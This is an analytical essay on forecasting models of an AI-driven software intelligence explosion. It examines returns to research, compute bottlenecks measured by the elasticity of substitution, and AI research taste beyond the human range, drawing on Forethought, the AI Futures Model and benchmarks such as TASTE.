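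Even a perfect estimate for human researchers would describe a limited range. In four of the five areas above, research input grew between fourfold and tenfold over the period. In the Forethought model, the workforce doubles whenever software doubles, so ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold. (This comes on top of the 900-fold increase in labour on the day full automation begins, whose effect the model handles separately, as the initial speed-up.)

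Computer vision is the exception, with its 590-fold growth in researchers, but the return measured over that growth may not apply to frontier AI research. Computer vision grew from almost nobody to a large community at a time when there was a great deal to discover. Frontier AI research already employs thousands of people and is many doublings further on.

The growth would also happen much faster. Human fields took a decade or two to grow by these amounts, and newcomers could read what others had found before choosing a problem. An AI workforce might grow as much within months. The model represents crowding with the exponent λ. Forethought's median assumptions of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2. If thousands of copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas, λ would be lower than for people. With α and β unchanged, λ = 0.4 gives r = 0.8. But AIs could also share results instantly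 and divide up work better than human researchers do, which would raise λ, and λ = 0.8 gives r = 1.6. Historical data only show crowding among humans, so they can't determine which value of λ is closer to the truth for AIs.

### How returns fall as software improves

The assumption includes both a starting value of r and a straight-line fall to zero. Forethought says the straight line could be wrong in either direction, and the choice of path greatly affects how fast progress becomes. The table compares the straight line with a path on which r stays constant until software is within one OOM of the limits. In both cases, the limits are 36 doublings away (about eleven OOMs) and p, which controls how sharply the pace responds, is 0.3. Each entry is the fastest pace reached, as a multiple of the pace just after full automation.

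| Starting r | Straight-line fall | Constant until the last OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 | 2.2 times | 17 times |
| 2.5 | 6 times | 61 times |

If r starts at Forethought's median and declines in a straight line, progress barely accelerates. The pace has risen by only 14% when r reaches 1, after six doublings, and progress slows from then on. Nearly all of the increase in pace comes from the initial speed-up. With the same starting value, the pace would increase threefold if returns held up for longer, and there would be no acceleration if they dropped sooner.

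The straight line also affects the starting value, because Forethought uses it for the last deduction in the chain. A modeller who thinks returns stay constant until late should remove that deduction and start at 1.7. This one belief therefore changes both the curve and the starting value, which moves the modeller from the top left of the table to the middle right and raises the peak from 1.1 to 17 times.

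Forethought argues for a decline because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and software may come to resemble the average field. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that r is about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

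That finding means only that progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed constant, which is true whenever β is above zero. r can still be above 1. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1, for example, ideas get harder to find but r is 5. Computer hardware seems to be a case like this. Forethought's March paper cites Davidson's earlier estimates that r was about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it adds that both may be somewhat too high. Hardware improved enormously over that time, and its returns stayed above those of the wider economy.

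Another gap in the comparison between fields is that it only shows that some fields have higher returns than others at a given time. To predict a decline in software, a modeller needs evidence that individual fields move from high returns to low ones as they mature, and of how fast they do so. Estimates for the economy as a whole don't provide that, and they are fragile because the statistical link between research input and American productivity turned out to be so weak. At some point r must decline, because research can't improve software that has reached its limits, but the analogy gives little help in predicting when the decline will begin.

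### Gains that depend on scale

Growing hardware may have contributed more to past algorithmic progress than Forethought's deductions allow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compare the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, on which modern language models are based. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain was about 77-fold.

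Going from 7.9 to 29 is almost two doublings of efficiency, and it required no new idea, because the transformer became more valuable as training runs grew. An analyst who measures efficiency at the frontier every year would record those doublings as algorithmic progress and credit them to the research done at the time. The estimated r would then be higher than the return researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, where an invention's value would stop rising after its adoption.

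In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found no dependence on scale when they compared Adam with SGD, two methods for adjusting a model during training, or a modern transformer with an earlier version. But the switch to transformers was a very large gain, so an estimate of past progress that includes it could be far off when applied to a period of fixed hardware, even if most other improvements work equally well at any scale.

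An extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how abruptly returns could fall. It sets capabilities equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose A is 1 and T is 1,000 when AI takes over the research, and T stays fixed. For about the first ten doublings of A, capabilities grow in proportion to A, as they do under the usual formula, A × T. After that, A exceeds T, and raising it further adds nothing to capabilities. If research labour depends on capabilities, the return to the whole loop then drops from its full value to zero.

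The straight-line assumption excludes this possibility because it ties the decline in r to the physical limits of software. In this example, r drops when algorithms have advanced too far for the available compute to make use of them, which could happen long before software reaches any physical limit. Nobody proposes the formula as a realistic description, and the experiments with Adam and SGD are evidence against such a strict dependence, but a modeller can still use the formula to test a forecast.

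### The case for higher returns

People who expect high returns can reply that researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more compute. If compute stopped growing, a large AI workforce would concentrate on the scale it had, and might find improvements that people had passed over. The transformer results don't rule this out, because they measure how existing inventions respond to scale and can't show what a determined search at one scale would find.

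The number of experiments can also grow while hardware stays fixed. Forethought's March paper points out that if better algorithms made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Small experiments can also be informative about large systems. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting generally need little compute, so the deductions for fixed hardware may hardly apply to them.

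Supporters of high returns can also question the evidence from computer vision, because a narrow count of researchers may have exaggerated the growth in input. According to Forethought, a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for vision. The last deduction also depends on the date of full automation. If it came in 2028 instead of 2030, software progress at Forethought's assumed rate would have used up about one OOM less of the possible improvements, and r would start at about 1.4. That argument works only if AI hasn't sped up progress before 2028, since faster progress would use up the same improvements sooner.

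These replies make an r above 1 defensible, and they are most persuasive for work done after the main training run, where experiments need little compute. But the chain has no measurement of that part of software research, only the factor of 1.45. A modeller who uses post-training work to justify high returns needs a record of how much post-training techniques have improved AI systems and how much research effort the improvements took.

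## Judging whether limited compute would hold back abundant AI researchers

Forethought cuts r by a quarter in one of its adjustments because experiment compute would stop growing, but the size of that cut is a guess. Modellers have to estimate how much faster research would go if a company had 900 times as much labour but only the chips it owns today. The AI researchers might redesign their work around the shortage, or most of them might end up waiting for chips. The speedup depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. Historical series don't reveal σ because both inputs grew together, so people debating its value rely on prices, comparisons with other industries and arguments about how research works.

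### The cap on speed-up

In the CES function given earlier, research effort is (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With experiment compute fixed at 1, effort therefore rises towards a cap of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives this cap for three values of ρ, and the effort that 900 times as much labour would provide. The last column converts effort into the pace of software progress, using Forethought's median of 0.6 for λ, the crowding exponent.

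| σ | ρ | Cap on effort | Effort with labour × 900 | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 | 4.8 | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0 | none | 30 | 7.7 times |

Moving ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 raises the cap more than fivefold. The practical difference is smaller, because a 900-fold increase in labour reaches only a third of a cap of 32. The bottom row, which has no cap, is close to the eightfold initial speed-up that Forethought uses as its median estimate.

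The cap also depends on the weights, which equal each input's share of research spending at the start. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of that spending, which lowers the three caps to 1.5, 2.8 and 7.6. Compute matters even at σ = 1, where there is no cap, because r includes only labour's share of the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, but Ho and Whitfill note that a labour share of one-third would cut them all below 1.

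A σ below 1 also makes an acceleration harder to sustain, because labour's weight shrinks as labour becomes abundant. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights before automation, labour's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.06 after the 900-fold jump. Forethought's median r of 1.2 would fall in proportion, to about 0.15. Research would still run faster than before automation, but each doubling of software would take much longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu show more generally that, with σ below 1 and hardware fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

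Several modellers have settled the question by assumption, as Forethought did by setting σ at 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute and acknowledges that its model therefore can't describe when a shortage would prevent an explosion. These simplifications are legitimate, but a forecast built on any of them provides no evidence about compute bottlenecks.

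### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. Their method assumes that companies choose the mix of compute and employees that produces a given amount of research at the lowest cost. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should then rise by about σ per cent.

They collected figures up to 2024 for OpenAI (from 2016), DeepMind (from 2014), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (from 2023). Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They took the price of compute to be the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

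Their first specification uses labour and raw compute as the inputs to research and gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, at which labour can easily replace compute. The second replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimate is then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

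The two specifications can lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchases. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee. That large a response implies that compute and labor are substitutes, with σ at 2.6. Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew tenfold over the same period. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size would then cost five times as much relative to wages, but companies would be running only 40% fewer of them per employee. That small a response to a fivefold price rise implies that the inputs are complements, with σ at about 0.3.

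Choosing between the specifications therefore means deciding whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which specification is right, though in an earlier post about the work they leaned towards the second. They reasoned that if raw compute were the correct input, adding training run size to the regression should not have changed the result. They also conceded that if both specifications are wrong, the extra variable could make the estimate worse.

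The second estimate is less precise than it looks. Once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, its standard error is 0.42, so the 95% interval reaches about 0.7. With equal weights, that allows anything from no speed-up to a nearly sixfold increase in effort. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It stayed between 1.5 and 2.8 in most of their checks, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1. At σ = 0.89, 900 times as much labour would provide about 15 times the effort, half as much as Forethought's Cobb-Douglas form gives.

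Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, because the regression uses only changes, but drift in the ratio over time would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but taken at face value, their ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27. A constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

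Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A modeller can't use either number as a central estimate with much confidence, and averaging them makes little sense because they measure substitution between different things. The study is more useful for showing which further fact would settle the question.

### Whether research could adapt to scarce compute

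Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptics' case in a 2025 post for Epoch AI. They argued that if experiments and researchers' insight are complements, software progress can accelerate only until compute runs short. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy, where complements are common. They cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Davidson replied in April 2025 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that compute would limit progress less than such estimates imply.

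He has good reason to distrust the borrowed number. A factory's machines do a narrow range of jobs, but a company can move chips between experiments within minutes. Manufacturing data also include no change in the ratio of labour to capital close to 900-fold. These objections weaken the case for 0.7 without supporting any other value. Erdil and Barnett could reply that some prior is necessary, and that most production involves inputs that are hard to replace.

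The history of AI research is better evidence against σ = 0.7, at least for raw compute. According to a commenter on Davidson's post, experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and frontier research labour by three or four. At σ = 0.7, a 10,000-fold rise in compute relative to labour would have reduced spending on compute 40-fold relative to spending on labour, but no such decline has happened. Davidson accepted the objection and said that ρ should be above −0.2 in the raw-compute version. He thought the objection was weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because he guessed that the number of those experiments had fallen slightly while labour, adjusted for quality and crowding, had grown perhaps tenfold. On those figures, he thought ρ = −0.4 was roughly realistic.

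Whether limited compute would hold back abundant AI researchers depends largely on how big their experiments need to be. Davidson argues that researchers could learn more from small experiments, and some important discoveries support him. The original transformer, for example, needed around 10^19 operations, several orders of magnitude fewer than a frontier training run today. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of history, because the largest advances needed a lot of compute to show their value. Both findings can be true. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a single small test would have underestimated it, but several tests of increasing size could have revealed the trend.

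Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. More research might improve predictions from small experiments, but those experiments may become less informative as the frontier moves away from them. Davidson also pointed out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He reasoned that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But leading companies' budgets grew too, which weakens this argument. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size for half the cost of training it.

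Better choice of experiments is harder to dismiss, because neither specification accounts for it. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as identical, so their σ describes what happens when a company adds more of the same researchers, but a cleverer AI might also learn more from each run. In the CES function, the cap rises in proportion to the experiment input, so if AI researchers got ten times as much information from each unit of compute, a cap of 6 would become about 60. Whitfill and Wu include a term for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but hold it constant. How much a superhuman researcher could raise that term depends on research taste.

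One thought experiment is meant to show that the gain must be large. An AI company with OpenAI's chips would surely make much slower progress if its staff thought ten times as slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one, so it would be odd if improvements in speed and ability stopped mattering exactly at the present human level. Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but he notes an answer. The slow company wouldn't have time to use all its chips, whereas researchers at real companies ask for more compute, which suggests that compute is already holding them back.

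Davidson's remaining argument is that AI researchers could move to work that needs few large experiments, such as post-training techniques or faster code. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, so they expect it to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new architectures. But some of this work has limited room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve only twofold. An AI workforce that concentrated on such work could progress quickly for a year and then face the same shortage of experiments.

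Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, an objection commenters raised to Whitfill and Wu's theoretical condition. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, so effort doubles whatever σ is. The cap then rises with every improvement. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this could happen when raw compute is the input. With near-frontier experiments, the gain cancels out because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research and for frontier training in the same proportion, as Chan and colleagues also point out. The company could stop training stronger models, so that experiments on its existing one would need less compute as algorithms improved. Its researchers would then be improving a model of fixed ability, and would have to hope that their results carried over to a better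 one.

Sceptics can also point to delays that more chips wouldn't remove. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and thousands of extra researchers can't shorten a run that is under way. Repeatedly improving one model after its main training would avoid some of the waiting, but nobody has measured how much a model can improve this way.

### Experiments that would measure substitution

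Ho and Whitfill propose replacing these arguments with trials. One would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and record how much each budget affects the software improvements they find. This would measure how much compute matters to the people in the trial. Another would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs also work in large ones. The result would bear directly on the choice between Whitfill and Wu's specifications, but Ho and Whitfill admit that this trial needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

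Cutting compute is the easier way to reach extreme ratios of labour to compute. Under constant returns, only this ratio determines how scarce compute is, so a company could approximate the forecast conditions by giving a team a small fraction of its usual chips. With equal weights, a tenfold cut would reduce effort to 18% of its former level if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1 and 43% if σ is 2. A trial could detect those differences, though teams might copy methods from colleagues with more compute, which would make scarcity look less harmful than it is.

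Randomising both inputs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would measure substitution most directly, but it is expensive. Their survey of managers is the cheapest alternative, and its three answers are in principle enough to calculate λ, the weights and σ. However, crowding makes the effect of σ even harder to detect in the pace of progress than in research effort. With λ at 0.6 and equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 19% if σ is 0.5 and by 25% if σ is 2.

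The most promising option is to run the trial with AI labour instead of human labour, because a company can vary AI labour a thousandfold and it is the input that matters for takeoff models. The tools for this now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI research agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. An experimenter can change that budget while keeping everything else the same, but would also have to vary the number of agents or how long they think to estimate σ. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI researcher 40 hours on one advanced chip and has a separate coding agent run the experiments it chooses. Repeating the test with 4 or 400 hours would show how much good choices of experiment can make up for scarce compute at that scale.

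No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind. In August 2025 Whitfill and Wu announced plans for trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. The closest published results lack part of the design. METR (2026) compares the returns to spending on AI agents and on human labour, which measures how well one kind of labour replaces another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that coding agents scored higher in runs where they used more compute, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs of fixed agent-model pairings. But the agents decided how much compute to use, and an agent may keep going, and so use more, because its search is already going well.

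Even a well-designed trial would measure σ only for the researchers who took part and the range of labour it covered. Beyond that range, σ could fall if useful small experiments ran out, or rise if researchers found ways of working that make sense only when labour is almost free. A short trial would also tend to make compute look more limiting than it would be in the long run. A team that loses its chips for a month will mostly wait or scale down existing plans, but it would have reason to develop methods that use less compute if it expected the shortage to last for years.

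A trial with today's AI agents can show what happens when there are more of them. But the forecast also depends on superhuman researchers, who would choose and interpret experiments better than anyone in the trial, and running the trial for longer would not show their effect. They could raise the cap a lot even if σ stayed at the value estimated in the trial.

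## Setting research taste beyond the human range

A company whose chips are all in use can still speed up its research by learning more from each experiment. The AI Futures Model has a separate variable for this, research taste, defined as the value a researcher gets from each experiment they select. The model's developers expect taste to drive most of any software explosion, because faster coding helps less and less once experiment compute runs short. They therefore have to choose values for research taste that exceed any human's.

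### How the AI Futures Model measures taste

In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarised the model after talking to its developers, gives a taste of 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The factor is therefore about 1.53.

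AIs have a place on the same scale. An AI moves up by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold, which makes taste a power of effective compute:

T = constant × E^m

Eli Lifland's median settings put m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, at 0.248. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8, and an AI needs about 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute to get from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile. Lifland says the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months, is four OOMs in the model. At that pace, an AI would cross the upper half of the human range in about 17 months.

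The developers estimated this rate from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. That is a reasonable start, but it assumes that taste improves like skills that are easier to test. An AI can find out at once whether it solved a maths problem, but it may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction.

Taste then enters the equation for software progress:

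Ṡ = S^(1−β) × T × X

X is experiment throughput, which combines coding labour with experiment compute. The median elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so for a given amount of compute, even unlimited coding labour can raise X only to a finite limit. Doubling taste, by contrast, doubles the pace of progress however scarce compute is, and the model applies no crowding penalty to it. This follows from defining taste as value per experiment, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how far taste can rise.

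### Past the best human

If three standard deviations are worth a factor of 3.7, nine are worth 3.7³, or about 50 (45 with the more exact 3.1 standard deviations). Kwa said he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. No human population is large enough to contain such a person, so the estimate comes entirely from the assumption that every standard deviation is worth the same factor.

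Lifland replied that the full model has a limit on taste, which makes its growth slower than exponential in practice, although an exponential remains a good approximation around the human range. Lifland also cited a survey of 12 people, which suggests that the gain per standard deviation is roughly constant within that range.

The limit prevents absurd values, but human data can't show where to put it. Suppose taste levels off smoothly at 1,000, so that the exponential figure T becomes T/(1 + T/1,000). A researcher at the 99.9th percentile then has a taste of 3.69, and an AI at nine standard deviations has 43. If taste levels off at 100 instead, the researcher has 3.57 and the AI has 31. At 20, the researcher has 3.1 and the AI has only 14. Nobody can measure a researcher's taste precisely enough to tell 3.69 from 3.57, and even 3.1 would be hard to rule out.

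From survey answers about parts of the human range, the developers divided the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher by the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that the gain per standard deviation is the same over both ranges. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100.

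These ratios understate any change, because the range from the median to the top includes the range from the 90th percentile to the top. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 0.95 means the upper part of the range is about 9% less steep than the lower part. If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, and the 99.9th percentile stayed at 3.7, taste at nine standard deviations would be about 22 instead of 45. A survey of 12 people can't distinguish a constant gain from one that shrinks this slowly. The survey gives some reason to reject a sharp flattening near the top of the human range, as long as the respondents judged their colleagues well, but it contains no evidence about taste above that range.

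One argument for a steeper curve is that the world's most capable researcher can find ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before, so nobody has used up the ones that are easy for that researcher. Tom Davidson, discussing his own model, thought this would raise the returns to intelligence above the human range. He suggested testing it by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best. If the effect is strong, the ratio between them should already be well above 1, but the survey doesn't show that.

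*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues more broadly that the limit on research taste is far off. The best researchers seem perhaps ten times better than those at the 90th percentile, yet their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. A human population trillions of times larger should therefore contain people at least ten times better than today's best, and minds with a different design could be better still.

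The size of that gain depends on the assumed spread of human taste. Among 10,000 researchers, the best should be about 3.7 standard deviations above the median, and among a trillion times as many, about 8.2. At the AI Futures Model's factor of 1.53 per standard deviation, the best person in the larger population would have about 7 times the taste of today's best. The essay's tenfold gap between the 90th percentile and the best implies a factor of 2.6 per standard deviation, which raises that multiple to about 70. But the essay's estimate of taste is based on results, and successful researchers also attract better collaborators and more compute, so a tenfold difference in results may come from a much smaller difference in taste.

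A modeller could also define taste so that it has diminishing returns. *Pseudocode for the model*, unfinished notes for another takeoff simulation, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the largest efficiency gain for the time it takes. If one standard deviation of experiment quality is worth a factor of two, the best of 10 draws is typically 2.8 times as good as the median experiment, the best of 100 is 5.5 times as good, the best of 1,000 is 9 times, and the best of 10,000 is 14 times. Each tenfold increase in T multiplies the quality of the chosen experiment by a smaller factor than the one before, and no team can do better than the best experiment in the pool. The lognormal version has no pool, so without the added limit an AI could always find a better experiment.

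### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better taste speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. The developers call it a taste-only singularity if this loop accelerates with no help from extra compute or better coding. With compute and throughput fixed, effective compute grows only through software, so T is proportional to S^m. Putting that into the equation for software progress gives

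Ṡ/S = constant × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, so the growth rate rises as software improves. The ratio m/β corresponds to r in the Forethought model, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

Lifland's medians are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, m exceeds β and the doublings get shorter. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The developers say the forecast changed from acceleration to deceleration mostly because they found another way to estimate how quickly AI taste improves, though they had still not observed any research by a superhuman AI.

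The table shows how the result depends on m, with β held at 0.315 and throughput fixed. The calculation leaves out the limit on taste and assumes that software is doubling once a month at the start.

| m | Length of each taste doubling compared with the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49% longer | 6.1 months | 30 months | 79 months |
| 0.25 | 20% longer | 4.4 months | 9 months | 32 months |
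| 0.315 | the same | 3.2 months | 3.2 months | 16 months |
| 0.38 | 11% shorter | 2.5 months | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| 0.45 | 19% shorter | 2.0 months | 0.9 months | 7 months |

Small revisions to the inputs could move the median case across the threshold. m would reach 0.315 if the researcher at the 99.9th percentile were worth 5.3 median researchers instead of 3.7, with AIs still climbing the same number of standard deviations per OOM. It would also reach 0.315 if AIs needed 1.8 OOMs instead of 2.3 to climb from the median to the 99.9th percentile (13 months instead of 17 at the GPT-4 to GPT-5 pace). A β below 0.248 would have the same effect. None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the median forecast of a slowing loop deserves little confidence. Even a slowing loop could be fast, because compute keeps growing in the full model and better coding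 also contributes.

A commenter on the model questioned whether taste can grow this way. The commenter argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, so it depends on how many experiments they have seen and how much they learn from each. Taste also goes out of date as the field moves to problems where the old rules no longer apply. If progress doubles in speed, taste goes out of date twice as fast, and researchers need twice as many experiments just to maintain it. With experiment compute fixed, the loop could then accelerate only if AIs also learned more from each experiment. AIs have some advantages in this respect, because every copy could learn from every experiment the company runs. Even so, m may fall as progress speeds up, and data on how AIs passed through the human range at today's pace would not reveal that.

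### One survey, two readings

An exchange under Davidson and Houlden's Forethought post shows how easily estimates of the gap between median and top researchers can go wrong, even though this is supposed to be the part of the calculation that people can judge from experience. Davidson was checking how much his model relied on AIs becoming cleverer. His median settings implied that ten times as much effective training compute would make researchers progress four times as fast. He compared this with a figure based on the AI 2027 survey of researchers at AI companies and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one.

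Davidson took 2.5 from the survey as the gain from replacing median researchers with top ones, and got a speed-up of only 1.5 per order of magnitude. A commenter pointed out that 2.5 was the gain from replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers. The gain from replacing a staff of only median researchers was 6.25. The larger number is right for an AI workforce because improving the AI improves every copy. Davidson accepted the correction, and his result rose to 2.2.

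In the AI Futures Model, the loop accelerates if taste grows by a factor of more than 10^0.315, or about 2.1, per OOM. The first reading of the survey is well below that threshold, the corrected one is slightly above it, and Davidson's median settings are far above it. The comparison with Davidson is rough because his figures cover everything that makes a cleverer researcher more productive, including skills other than taste. Greenblatt's estimate of 2.2 also assumes that some of the extra effective compute goes into running more or faster copies, so it is too low as a measure of capability alone. The commenter thought 4 would still fall within a reasonable 90% interval around the corrected figure.

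The smaller number, 2.5, compares the top researchers with the staff a company actually has, so it is the right one for estimating what the company would gain on the day AIs match its best researchers. The larger number is for calculating how much AI taste improves on the way from median to top, and modellers extend the growth rate derived from it beyond the top.

The two survey answers also bear on another of Kwa's doubts. The AI Futures Model calculates a company's taste as the average across its researchers, with AIs replacing any human they surpass. Kwa thought the top 0.3% of researchers must contribute more than 0.3% × 3.7, since they set the direction for everyone else. If a company of top researchers is 6.25 times as productive as one of median researchers, and 2.5 times as productive as the real company, then the real company is 2.5 times as productive as the all-median one. Averaging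 a lognormal distribution whose 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times the median makes the real company only 1.09 times as productive as the all-median one. The survey respondents seem to agree with Kwa that a few good people raise the output of the whole company.

Lifland said the developers had meant to replace the average with another rule but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need to give each human and AI a budget of experiment compute, which he expected to be complicated. The model also ignores any gain from humans and AIs combining different strengths. Correcting the average would make the arrival of top-level AI researchers less dramatic, because the company would already get much of the benefit of its best people's taste. It would not change m, so the condition for a taste-only singularity would stay the same.

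Kwa also suspects that coding and taste may be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones, and METR's simpler model doesn't separate them. If he is right, modellers could learn something about taste from data on how quickly AIs master longer coding tasks. Otherwise, they need to measure AI research judgement directly.

### What tests of AI judgement have found

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026) gives AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asks which proposal in each pair is better, and compares their answers with the preferences of human researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and every other frontier model tested was within two standard deviations of chance, which for 92 pairs means between about 40% and 60%. Human experts scored 77%.

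Anthropic estimated the human score by drawing a different researcher's rating for each proposal and counting the higher-rated proposal as preferred. Another researcher had rated both proposals in only 50 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a comparison more favourable to AI, in which research directions proposed by AI and by people were judged on quality. Claude Opus 4.7's proposals were judged better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. The post concludes that at 50% human taste is no longer better than the AI's. That is true only for the kind of decision tested and the people who took part, and the weak results on TASTE suggest that it doesn't extend to all research judgement.

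A win rate also can't be used directly in a takeoff model, because the parameter T depends on how widely proposals vary in value, which a win rate doesn't measure. If AI and human proposals vary equally in quality, a 60% win rate means that the AI's average is about 0.36 standard deviations higher. The AI's proposals are then typically worth 28% more if one standard deviation doubles a proposal's value, and about 130% more if it multiplies the value by ten.

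Expert opinions of untested ideas can also be misleading. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers in natural language processing write ideas and review them alongside an AI's, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Once reviewers could see the results, their ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than their ratings of the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Although the models are now old, the studies still show that an idea can impress experts and then fail when tested.

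### Why agreement with experts is the wrong yardstick

Suppose two experts each pick the better of two proposals 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree about 77% of the time, as experts do on TASTE. An AI with perfect judgement would agree with either expert 87% of the time, losing marks whenever that expert was wrong. Another AI that had learned to predict expert opinion, mistakes included, could score just as well or better. A high score therefore can't distinguish superhuman taste from good imitation. If experts share the same mistakes, for example because they all favour a fashionable method, the AI with perfect judgement could score below the experts.

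Tests of superhuman taste need a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, a test of whether models can predict, before anyone tries an approach, that it will produce insights or improvements. The benchmark ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. Citations accumulate after publication, so an AI could in principle predict them better than any expert. But they partly measure fame and fashion, so an AI might do well by predicting what researchers will talk about.

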